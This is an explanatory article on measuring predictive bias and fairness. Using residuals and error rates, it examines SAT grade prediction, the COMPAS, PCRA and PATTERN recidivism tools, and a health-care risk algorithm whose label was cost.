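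The SAT underpredicts women's grades and overpredicts the grades of men, Black students and, slightly, Hispanic students. The residuals at each college average zero by construction, so underprediction for one group always comes with overprediction for another.

The average grade predicted from the SAT alone (the actual average minus the average residual) is 3.07 for men and 2.99 for women. The prediction is therefore 0.08 higher for men, but women's actual average is 0.20 higher than men's.

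White students' actual grades are 0.44 higher than Black students' on average. Predicting grades from the SAT alone splits this gap into a mean difference of 0.27 and a residual difference of 0.17. The figures are 0.21 and 0.23 with high school grades alone, and 0.31 and 0.13 with both. A college that drops the test and relies on high school grades therefore narrows the gap in its predictions, but overpredicts Black students' grades by more.

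Marini and colleagues call the errors minor. When they used both predictors and divided each group's average error by a standard deviation, only one group, 319 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, reached 0.20, the conventional threshold for a small effect. But this method compares each group's average error with zero rather than with another group's. Even when the formula uses both predictors, women's and men's average residuals differ by 0.20 grade points, about a quarter of the standard deviation of grades.

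The size of the gap also depends on the colleges. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) found that at the highly selective "Ivy-Plus" colleges, students from different backgrounds with the same SAT or ACT scores did about equally well, according to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation. All these figures describe only students who enrolled. The 2019 study is still the only one devoted to prediction by group on the College Board's list, *SAT Validity*, although the test has since gone digital.

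### How an unreliable test produces a gap

A residual gap can arise even if a test measures everyone the same way. Suppose a test score equals a person's ability plus luck, and luck averages zero at every level of ability. Suppose also that reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability, is 0.8 in each of two groups, and that average ability is 1 in group H and 0 in group L.

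A very high score probably owes something to good luck, so the best estimate of someone's ability lies between their score and their group's average. With bell-shaped distributions:

E[ability | score, group] = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average

Among people who score 1, expected ability is 1.0 in group H and 0.8 in group L. The gap is 0.2 at every score. If grades depended only on ability, members of L would on average earn lower grades than members of H with the same scores, and a formula fitted to H would overpredict L's grades by 0.2.

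The common line splits the error between the groups. If they are equally large and scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each, the line is:

predicted ability = 0.08 + 0.84 × score

Group L has an average score of 0, so its average prediction is 0.08, compared with a true average of 0. Group H's average prediction is 0.92, compared with a true average of 1. The mean residuals are −0.08 for L and +0.08 for H, so by Cleary's rule the test is biased in favor of L.

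Yet people of equal ability have the same expected score whatever their group, because a person's expected score equals their ability. The test is therefore unbiased if we compare people of equal ability, but biased if we compare people with equal scores. A more reliable test would reduce the conflict. At a reliability of 0.9, the gap at equal scores is 0.1.

Unreliability could explain part of the overprediction for Black and Hispanic students, who have lower average SAT scores than white students, but it cannot explain the gap between women and men. Women in the College Board's sample averaged 591 in reading and writing and 574 in math, compared with 602 and 613 for men, so unreliability should cause overprediction for women, but their grades are underpredicted.

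Something else must therefore be involved. Marini and colleagues list factors suggested by earlier research, including the quality of early schooling, how well students adjust to college, and whether they choose courses with lenient or strict grading. They report that researchers have struggled to isolate any one of these. Course choice also makes grade average a less trustworthy label, because the same average can reflect easy or hard courses. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* examined data on 363,004 students at 107 institutions and found appreciably stronger correlations between admissions measures and performance after controlling for the courses students took.

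Errors in predicted grades may depend more on a student's high school than on the student's race. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential prediction for disadvantaged students and schools*, followed 2011 graduates of New York City's public high schools into the City University of New York. Once they accounted for the characteristics of the schools, they found no racial difference in prediction among students from the same high school. Overprediction was larger for students from schools that enrolled a greater share of Black and Hispanic students. A college that compared residuals only by race would not have seen this difference between schools.

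### Doubts about the significance test

Researchers usually add a formal test to Cleary's rule. If X is the test score, Y the later performance, and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, they fit:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

The coefficient b₃ is the difference between the slopes of the two groups' lines. If b₃ is zero, the lines are parallel and b₂, the difference between their intercepts, is the vertical distance between them. The researchers then check whether adding each term improves the fit by more than chance would.

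After 40 years of such tests, most specialists in hiring had concluded that slopes rarely differ between groups, and that when intercepts differ, the common line overpredicts minority workers' performance. In 2010, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce argued in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* that the procedure would tend to produce both findings whether or not they were true.

They argue that most studies were too small to detect differences in slope. The typical sample in hiring research is around 100 people, according to reviews. By their calculation, even a study that compared 17,020 white workers with 1,212 Black workers had only a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference of the size found, while researchers usually aim for 80%. Unequal group sizes, unreliable performance ratings and the absence of rejected applicants from the data all make slope differences harder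 to detect.

Statistical tests for intercept differences have the opposite problem. They too often find a difference where none exists, because of the unreliability described above, as Linn and Werts had already illustrated in 1971. Aguinis and colleagues consider a test with a reliability of 0.8 and two groups whose average scores are one standard deviation apart, with no true difference in intercepts. The false alarm rate should be 5%, but it is about 12% with 250 people and 46% with 1,500. It rises with sample size because the artificial gap created by unreliability becomes easier to detect. In their simulations, which covered nearly 16 billion samples, the rate exceeded 80% in some conditions where the slopes also differed.

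As Aguinis and colleagues say, the argument about slopes shows that earlier studies could have missed a difference, not that one exists. The argument about intercepts depends on what the test is for. If the question is whether ability leads to the same performance in both groups, a gap in intercepts caused by the test's unreliability is an artifact. But employers and colleges see only scores, and for them the overprediction is real, because people from the lower-scoring group will on average do worse than the formula predicts.

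Mattern and Patterson replied in 2013 with data on more than 475,000 college students, enough to overcome most of the concern about sample size. They found only small differences in slope, and again found overprediction for Black and Hispanic students and underprediction for women. In 2016, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, compared 257,336 women with 220,433 men from 176 colleges, and also compared ethnic groups. They concluded that the differences varied between colleges by more than statistical artifacts could explain. A national average residual may therefore be a poor guide to the residual at a particular college.

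### Thorndike's and Cole's alternatives

In the 1970s several researchers rejected Cleary's rule because they thought a test could satisfy it and still keep out too many people who would have succeeded.

Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that colleges select from each group in proportion to its success rate. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the shares selected should also be in the ratio 50 to 80. The number selected divided by the number who would succeed is then the same in both groups. If that quotient is 1, the mean residual of the decisions is zero in each group.

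Nancy Cole, of the American College Testing Program, proposed instead that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that computer scientists rediscovered this condition in 2016 as equal true positive rates, or equivalently equal false negative rates. The original classifier in the worked example meets Cole's rule, since 70% of the positives in each group get a yes. It fails Thorndike's because it gives 0.90 yeses per positive in A and 1.17 in B.

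To compare the rules, Cole imagined 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. Minority applicants average one standard deviation lower on the test but half a standard deviation lower on later performance. The test correlates 0.5 with performance in both groups, and the two groups have the same regression line, so the test passes Cleary's rule. If everyone were admitted, 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would succeed.

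| Rule | Minority selected | Majority selected | What the rule equalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 4.5% | 23.9% | Lowest predicted performance accepted |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% | Number selected per person who would succeed |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% | Chance of selection for those who would succeed |

A school that admits the applicants with the highest predictions from the common line accepts about 37% of the majority applicants who would succeed, but only about 10% of the minority applicants who would. This happens because the test correlates only weakly with performance. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups on the test corresponds to a gap of half a standard deviation in performance, so selecting on the test separates the groups far more than selecting on actual performance would.

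Cole argued that applicants should not be disadvantaged because a college has failed to find a better test. Under Cleary's rule, a college that predicts one group's grades poorly will require higher test scores from that group. In one of Cole's cases, the college would admit no minority applicants even though 15.9% of them could succeed. Switching to Cole's rule modestly lowered the share of admitted students who succeeded, from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75% in the two cases where the switch made the most difference.

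The obvious objection to Cole's and Thorndike's rules is that they usually require a lower cutoff for one group, so two applicants with identical predictions can get different decisions because of their race. Thorndike accepted that fairness based on individual predictions would always conflict with fairness based on group outcomes. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that American colleges may not consider race in admissions, so they cannot set a different cutoff for each racial group.

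### Darlington's comparison

Richard Darlington explained the conflict in 1971 by writing the rules as correlations. Let r(G, X) be the correlation between group and test score, r(G, Y) between group and later performance, and r(X, Y) between score and performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the rules can be written this way only if the variables are normally distributed.

Cleary's rule requires that group membership add nothing to the prediction of performance once the score is known, which means r(G, Y) = r(G, X) × r(X, Y). A third rule, which Cole's model also satisfies, reverses the roles of score and performance, so that group membership adds nothing to the prediction of the score once performance is known. Solving each for the correlation between group and score gives:

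Cleary: r(G, X) = r(G, Y) / r(X, Y)
Thorndike: r(G, X) = r(G, Y)
Cole: r(G, X) = r(G, Y) × r(X, Y)

Darlington added a fourth rule, r(G, X) = 0, which amounts to demographic parity. Suppose group correlates 0.2 with performance, as in Darlington's graph, and the test correlates 0.5 with performance. A fair test would then have a correlation with group of 0.40 under Cleary's rule, 0.20 under Thorndike's, 0.10 under Cole's and 0 under the fourth rule.

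The first three agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. Otherwise, making the test less accurate moves Cleary's and Cole's figures further apart, because Cleary's rule then allows scores to differ more between groups and Cole's requires them to differ less. If the test's correlation with performance fell below 0.2, no test could meet Cleary's rule, because its correlation with group would have to exceed 1. Thorndike's figure is always the geometric mean of the other two, but Darlington warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

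Darlington proposed that colleges state openly how much they valued admitting members of a group and add that amount to the group's predictions. In Cole's example, a college that used a bonus of half a standard deviation of performance would admit 20% of each group. In 1976, a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* covered more criteria, including equalized odds, which requires both true positive and true negative rates to be equal across groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on such definitions then largely stopped, partly because no one could determine statistically which values a college should adopt.

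### Error rates return to college prediction

Testing companies now use some of these measures again. *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025) is a report from ACT, which makes the SAT's main rival. Sanchez used data on 4,711 students at ten public colleges in one southern state to predict whether a student would earn at least a C average. Sanchez divided each group's true positive rate by that of a reference group, did the same for four other measures, and treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. Ordinary logistic regression, particularly with ACT scores, tended to do better on these ratios than a machine-learning model designed with fairness in mind. Leaving out race introduced no notable bias.

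That range allows large gaps in error rates when most students succeed. If a model correctly predicted success for 95% of the successful students in one group and 80% in another, the ratio would be 0.84 and the model would pass. But it would wrongly predict failure for 5% of successful students in the first group and 20% in the second.

Error rates can also seem to contradict residuals. In work described by the American Educational Research Association, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) found that models of college success were less accurate for racially minoritized students. According to Tech & Learning's *Colleges Are Using AI To Predict Student Success*, the models wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. SAT residuals, by contrast, show that the test overpredicts grades for Black and Hispanic students.

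A model can overpredict how many students in a group will graduate and still wrongly predict failure for a larger share of that group's graduates than of another group's. Suppose 50 of 100 students in one group graduate, and a model predicts that 52 will, including 37 of the actual graduates. In another group, 80 of 100 graduate, and the model predicts that 79 will, including 72 of the actual graduates. The model overpredicts the first group by two students and underpredicts the second by one, yet it wrongly predicts failure for 26% of the graduates in the first group and 10% in the second.

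## Recidivism risk scores: similar residuals, unequal error rates

Courts and prisons use risk scores much as colleges use admissions tests, to rank people by how they are likely to do later, but a high risk score hurts the person who gets it. The label is usually a new arrest within a few years. The best-known dispute over such scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software scores their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

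### ProPublica's count of errors

In 2016 ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. The table uses their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

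| | Black | White | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% | +24.0 points |
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% | +12.1 points |
| Mean residual | −7.4 points | +4.6 points | −12.0 points |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | +21.4 points |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | −19.7 points |
| New arrests among those with medium or high scores | 63.0% | 59.1% | +3.8 points |
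| New arrests among those with low scores | 35.0% | 28.8% | +6.1 points |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

The mean difference of 24 points is twice the gap in base rates, so by the identity the residual difference must be about −12 points. When read as yes/no predictions, the scores overpredict new arrests for Black defendants and underpredict them for white defendants.

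However, a mistake in the data makes the residuals less reliable than the error rates. ProPublica left out people it could not follow for two years unless they had already reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The mean residual over all defendants is about −1 point in ProPublica's data, but it would be about −7 points if the rearrest rate fell to 36.2% and the error rates stayed the same.

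### The replies

Northpointe replied that COMPAS was equally predictive for both races, since about the same share of Black and white defendants with medium or high scores were later arrested again. ProPublica agreed that this share was about 60% for both groups, but answered that the remaining 40% of predictions were wrong in different ways for Black and white defendants.

Both sides counted the same false alarms, 805 among Black defendants and 349 among white defendants, but divided them by different totals. False alarms made up 37% of Black defendants with a medium or high score and 41% of white defendants with such a score. They made up 45% of Black defendants with no new arrest and 23% of white defendants with no new arrest.

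Northpointe also disputed details of the analysis, objecting, for example, that some time intervals overlapped in the data on violent crime. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded the error but found that it affected only four of 10,985 defendants.

Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They objected that Northpointe had not designed these scores for defendants awaiting trial, that ProPublica had reduced three risk levels to two, and that a difference in average scores is not evidence of bias. They instead applied Cleary's rule to 5,278 people from ProPublica's files, testing whether a given score went with the same rearrest rate in both groups.

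| | Rearrest rate, Black | Rearrest rate, white |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 35% | 29% |
| Medium score | 56% | 53% |
| High score | 75% | 73% |

In a model that predicted new arrests from age, sex and race, Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 45% higher than those of white defendants of the same age and sex. Adding the COMPAS score reduced this difference to 9%, which was not statistically significant. The slope of the relationship between score and arrest did not differ significantly between Black and white defendants either.

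Flores and colleagues also found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race. If we pick two people of the same race, one with a new arrest and one without, the person with the new arrest has the higher score about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. But this statistic does not show whether scores are too high for a whole group, because adding one point to every Black defendant's score would leave the ranking of Black defendants unchanged.

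ProPublica had run the reverse regression, predicting the score from race, age, sex, criminal record and later arrests. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score. Flores and colleagues thought it illogical to predict a score from something that happened afterward. But including later arrests lets the regression, like Cole's rule, compare the scores of people with the same outcome. An imperfect test that satisfies Cleary's rule will generally fail such a comparison.

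### Residuals for a score from 1 to 10

A COMPAS score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of arrest, so we cannot subtract it from the label. ProPublica instead converted scores into yes/no predictions, which treats every medium score as a certain arrest. This is especially misleading for COMPAS's separate violent-crime score. In ProPublica's data, 41% of Black defendants had a medium or high score for violence and 14% had a new arrest for a violent offense. For white defendants, the figures were 20% and 9%. If each medium or high score were a prediction of a violent offense, the tool would greatly overpredict violence in both groups.

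A better method is to fit a risk curve. We estimate the rearrest rate at each score from all defendants together, use that rate as the prediction, and subtract it from the label. The simplest curve is a step function with one value each for low, medium and high scores. In the data of Flores and colleagues, the rearrest rates for both races combined were 32%, 55% and 75%, so each defendant gets a fitted score of 0.32, 0.55 or 0.75.

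| | Black | White | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with low, medium and high scores | 42%, 31%, 27% | 67%, 22%, 11% | |
| Average fitted score | 0.505 | 0.418 | +0.088 |
| Rearrest rate | 0.523 | 0.391 | +0.132 |
| Mean residual | +0.018 | −0.027 | +0.044 |
| Generalized false positive rate | 0.446 | 0.380 | +0.065 |
| Generalized false negative rate | 0.440 | 0.525 | −0.085 |

The residual difference is now small and has the opposite sign, because the yes/no predictions overpredicted arrests for Black defendants and the fitted scores slightly underpredict them. Counting a medium score as 1 instead of 0.55 raises the average more for the group with more medium scores, and counting a low score as 0 instead of 0.32 lowers it more for the group with more low scores. Together, these widen the gap between the groups' average predictions from 9 points to more than 20.

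The generalized error rates differ in the same direction as ProPublica's error rates, but by much less. Most of the gap ProPublica reported therefore depends on splitting the scores into two categories. The gap is still relevant if judges treat the scores this way, since a defendant is either released or not.

Residuals from a fitted curve average zero over all defendants by construction, so only the difference between groups is informative. The residuals cannot be used to tell whether COMPAS overestimates risk for everyone.

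### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination. Suppose a court knows everyone's true risk of reoffending and detains anyone whose risk is above 50%, regardless of race. Some of the people it detains would not have reoffended, because a 60% risk of reoffending leaves a 40% chance of not reoffending. A group with more members above the threshold will have more of these people, and usually a higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates, the court would have to use different thresholds for different races. It would then release some people while detaining others whose risk is lower.

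The Broward data allow a check on how much of the gap this explains. Suppose that low, medium and high scores each went with exactly the same rearrest rate for both races, namely the 32%, 55% and 75% above, and that only the number of people at each level differed. With medium and high scores counted as a yes, the error rates would be:

| | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, white |
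|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rearrest rate at each level | 41.7% | 21.9% | 26.8% | 51.3% |
| Actual | 42.3% | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% |

Almost the entire gap in false positive rates would remain, and the gap in false negative rates would be slightly larger than it actually is. ProPublica's error rates are therefore what we would expect from a score that means the same thing for both races, given how many people of each race got each score.

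Moving the threshold doesn't remove the gap. If only high scores count as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fall to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates grows from about two to nearly three.

One reply, from ProPublica, is that false alarms harm people who would not have reoffended, and in Broward County Black people in this group were wrongly flagged about twice as often as white people. The harm to them is no smaller because the disparity follows from the distribution of risk. Hellman would also treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason for suspicion.

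In the *UC Davis Law Review Online*, Hamilton analyzes the dispute as a contest of rhetoric. Hamilton examines three strategies: appealing to base rates, choosing which classification error to report, and choosing which measure of accuracy to report.

Another reply is that a group's risk distribution depends partly on what information the tool has about each person. If a tool had good information about white defendants but almost none about Black defendants, it might give every Black defendant a score near the group's average. Those scores could be perfectly calibrated, but if the average were above the threshold, the court would detain all the Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point and warn that a lender could discriminate with calibrated scores by considering applicants' neighborhoods and ignoring their individual finances. COMPAS does not seem to have this problem,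 since it ranks Black and white defendants about equally well.

### The federal probation tool

Federal probation officers use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), to decide how closely to supervise people and which services to offer them. It adds up 15 items on topics such as past arrests, work and drug use into a score of up to 18 points.

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, compared the scores of Black and white people under supervision. To isolate the effect of race, they matched each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offense, which gave them a sample of 33,074. The average score was 7.37 for Black people and 6.23 for white people, a standardized mean difference of 0.34.

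They then tested for predictive bias in the same way as Flores and colleagues. Overall, 31% of Black people and 24% of white people had a new arrest. Once they accounted for the PCRA score, race did not significantly improve the prediction. If the same risk curve fits both groups, the identity implies that their average predicted risks differ by about seven points, as their arrest rates do. The PCRA slightly overpredicted violent arrests for white people. Among those it rated as moderate risk, 14% of white people and 16% of Black people had a new arrest for violence.

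Without matching, the gaps were larger and the tool overpredicted more for white people. In the full sample of 48,475, the standardized mean difference was 0.56. White people's odds of a new arrest were 19% lower than those of Black people with the same score, and their odds of a violent arrest were 26% lower. Officers don't match people by age before scoring them, so the full sample is a better guide to how the tool treats the two groups in practice than the matched sample, which Skeem and Lowenkamp use as their main evidence.

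Criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap in average scores in the matched sample, or about 0.75 of the 1.14 points. Employment and education accounted for another 28%. Criminal history's share is large partly because it makes up half of the 18 possible points on the scale.

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has called criminal history a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp disagree, because a proxy would predict new arrests only through its link with race. In their data, violent arrest had a correlation of 0.21 with criminal history and 0.05 with race. They conclude that criminal history is a mediator, a factor that links race to later arrests, and estimate that it accounts for 76% of that link. These results do not explain why Black people in the sample had longer records. They acknowledge that criminal history reflects decisions by police and prosecutors as well as differences in offending.

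### Over- and underprediction in federal prisons

The federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend after release. It has separate versions for men and women, and for reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. The risk rating affects how soon prisoners go home. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programs, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn five more days.

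The First Step Act of 2018, which created the system, requires the Justice Department to check it every year for racial and ethnic neutrality. For the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), two outside consultants examined 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. They fitted a regression that predicted reoffending within three years from PATTERN score and race or ethnicity, then used it to calculate how much more or less often members of each group reoffended than white people with the same score. This figure is similar to the group's residual minus the residual for white people. A negative figure means PATTERN overpredicts reoffending for the group relative to white people.

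The results for men on the general version were:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 38% | 59% | 39% | 65% | 26% |
| Reoffended within three years | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| Difference from white men with the same score, in points | | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |

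Black and Native American men have the same false positive rate and almost the same false negative rate, but PATTERN overpredicts recidivism for Black men and strongly underpredicts it for Native American men. Someone who looked only at error rates would conclude that the tool treats the two groups alike. Asian men have the lowest false positive rate but the largest overprediction.

The women's results show that equal average scores do not rule out group bias. On the general version, Black women averaged 20.5 points and white women 20.3, but 27% of Black women reoffended, compared with 34% of white women. Compared with white women with the same score, Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend, Hispanic women were 4.4 points less likely, and Native American women were 11.1 points more likely.

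The violent version of PATTERN instead underpredicted violent reoffending by 4.9 points for Black men, 1.3 points for Hispanic men and 1.6 points for Black women, relative to white people of the same sex. Its other differences were not statistically significant.

The Justice Department rebuilt PATTERN after a review found errors in its scoring, and adopted the new version in April 2022. According to the National Institute of Justice, the new version neither caused nor solved the differences in prediction. The attorney general also changed the cutoffs between risk levels on the general versions that month, which reduced the tool's racial impact. New cutoffs can change how many people in each group qualify for extra credits, and therefore the error rates, but not how often people with a given score reoffend. The overprediction for Black women grew from 6.9 points among people released in 2018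 to 7.9 points among those released in 2019. It also grew for Black men, but shrank for Hispanic men from about 6 points to just over 4.

### Arrest is not the same as reoffending

All these comparisons rely mainly on arrests, which miss many crimes and depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. Suppose 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who don't. Police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second, whether or not the tool flagged them.

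| | True reoffending, both groups | Arrests, first group | Arrests, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Base rate | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Mean residual | +4 points | 0 | −12 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 22.5% | 28.4% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The tool treats the groups identically, but it looks biased against the second when judged by arrest records. Police never catch 160 of the reoffenders in that group. The tool correctly flags 96 of them, but they count as false alarms in the records.

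If police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, arrest data will hide some of the bias against Black people. Measured by true reoffending, PATTERN's overprediction for Black men would be larger than 6.6 points, and the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates would be wider than ProPublica reported. Wrongful arrests of Black people would also raise their recorded base rate, making overprediction harder to see. The false negative rate would also change if police watched people with high scores more closely, because they would catch more of the reoffenders the tool had flagged.

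A tool built from arrest data can reproduce the bias while having a mean residual of zero in each group. In the example, it would give the first group an average score of 0.36 and the second 0.24. It would not need group membership as an input, because past arrests would provide much of the same information.

Skeem and Lowenkamp answer that arrests for violent crime are a reasonably trustworthy label, because police have less discretion over a robbery than over drug use. They note that racial differences in arrest records for robbery are about the same as those in victims' descriptions of robbers, and that self-report surveys show similar differences for serious crimes. Tools like the PCRA also predict self-reported offenses. This is good evidence about violent crime, for which the PCRA and PATTERN both slightly underpredict for Black men or overpredict for white people. The evidence is much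 weaker for the general scores, which also count arrests for minor offenses.

Probation records are also a problem because officers who know a person's score may watch that person more closely and report more violations. Skeem and Lowenkamp therefore left violations of supervision rules out of their main labels, but PATTERN's general version counts a return to federal custody as reoffending.

In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced that it would work with the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a label based on new convictions instead of arrests. The National Institute of Justice suggested that this might reduce some of the differences in prediction, but did not know when the data would be ready. A conviction label would exclude arrests that prosecutors drop or courts reject, but it would still miss crimes that lead to no arrest.

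## Health-care risk scores: the residual depends on which outcome is predicted

Police records do not show everyone who reoffended, so nobody can fully check a recidivism score against actual reoffending. Hospital records contain several outcomes for the same patient, including what the care cost and how ill the patient was. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) checked one set of health-care risk scores against both outcomes in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The scores were nearly unbiased when judged by cost but strongly biased against Black patients when judged by illness.

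### One set of scores, two labels

Many American health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex needs help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to identify the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

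Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. A high score helped the patient, because the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

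| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, as a percentile | 50 | 52 |
| Average cost | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Average number of chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The difference in average scores is tiny and favors Black patients. At the two points in the table where white and Black patients had similar scores, Black patients' costs were 3% to 4% higher, so the algorithm nearly satisfied Cleary's rule with cost as the label. But at the enrollment cutoff, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

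A count of diagnoses could understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

The two labels give different results because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that distrust and discrimination also contribute to the gap. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

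Suppose that each chronic illness leads to $5,000 of care for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. A score of $20,000 then means four illnesses for a white patient and five for a Black patient. The cost residual is zero for both, yet the Black patient is sicker. Žliobaitė warned about this case, in which a model perfectly predicts a distorted label.

Black patients at this hospital had average costs 12% higher than white patients' but had 58% more chronic illnesses. Scores that matched the gap in costs therefore necessarily left out most of the gap in illness.

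### Training on a different label

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm can only predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

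| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Patients selected under the new label accounted for a smaller share of total costs than those selected under the old one, but almost the same share of avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays. Care management programs mainly try to prevent such emergencies, so the new label seems to serve their purpose almost as well.

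Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same inputs and training process but changed the predicted outcome from cost to an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

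Later work suggests that the problem with cost extends beyond one hospital. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* examined nearly two million people in three states on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Black enrollees had lower spending and received less of the recommended care for acute and chronic conditions, but they visited emergency departments much more often and had higher rates of preventive screening. The differences in spending and care remained among patients of the same doctors and hospitals.

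### What error rates add at the enrollment cutoff

Residuals measure how far scores are off, but not how many people lose a place as a result. That number depends on how many patients are near the cutoff, so error rates are useful for measuring it.

In the example of $5,000 of care per illness for white patients and $4,000 for Black patients, suppose a program is meant for people with at least five illnesses. Each group has 100 such people, of whom 40 have five illnesses, 30 have six and 30 have seven. The program enrolls everyone whose predicted cost is at least $25,000, and the predictions are perfect.

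| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost with five, six and seven illnesses | $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 | $20,000, $24,000, $28,000 |
| Mean cost residual | 0 | 0 |
| Enrolled, out of 100 in need | 100 | 30 |
| False negative rate, judged by illness | 0% | 70% |
| False negative rate, judged by cost | 0% | 0% |

The problem does not appear in the cost residuals, or in error rates when a positive is defined as a patient whose care cost at least $25,000.

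With illness as the label, the residual and the error rates both show the bias, but only the error rates depend on the cutoff. At equal scores, Black patients have 25% more illnesses than white patients. If the program lowers the cutoff to $20,000, it enrolls all 100 people in need from each group, so both false negative rates are zero. The bias then appears as false positives, because white patients with four illnesses qualify and Black patients with four do not.

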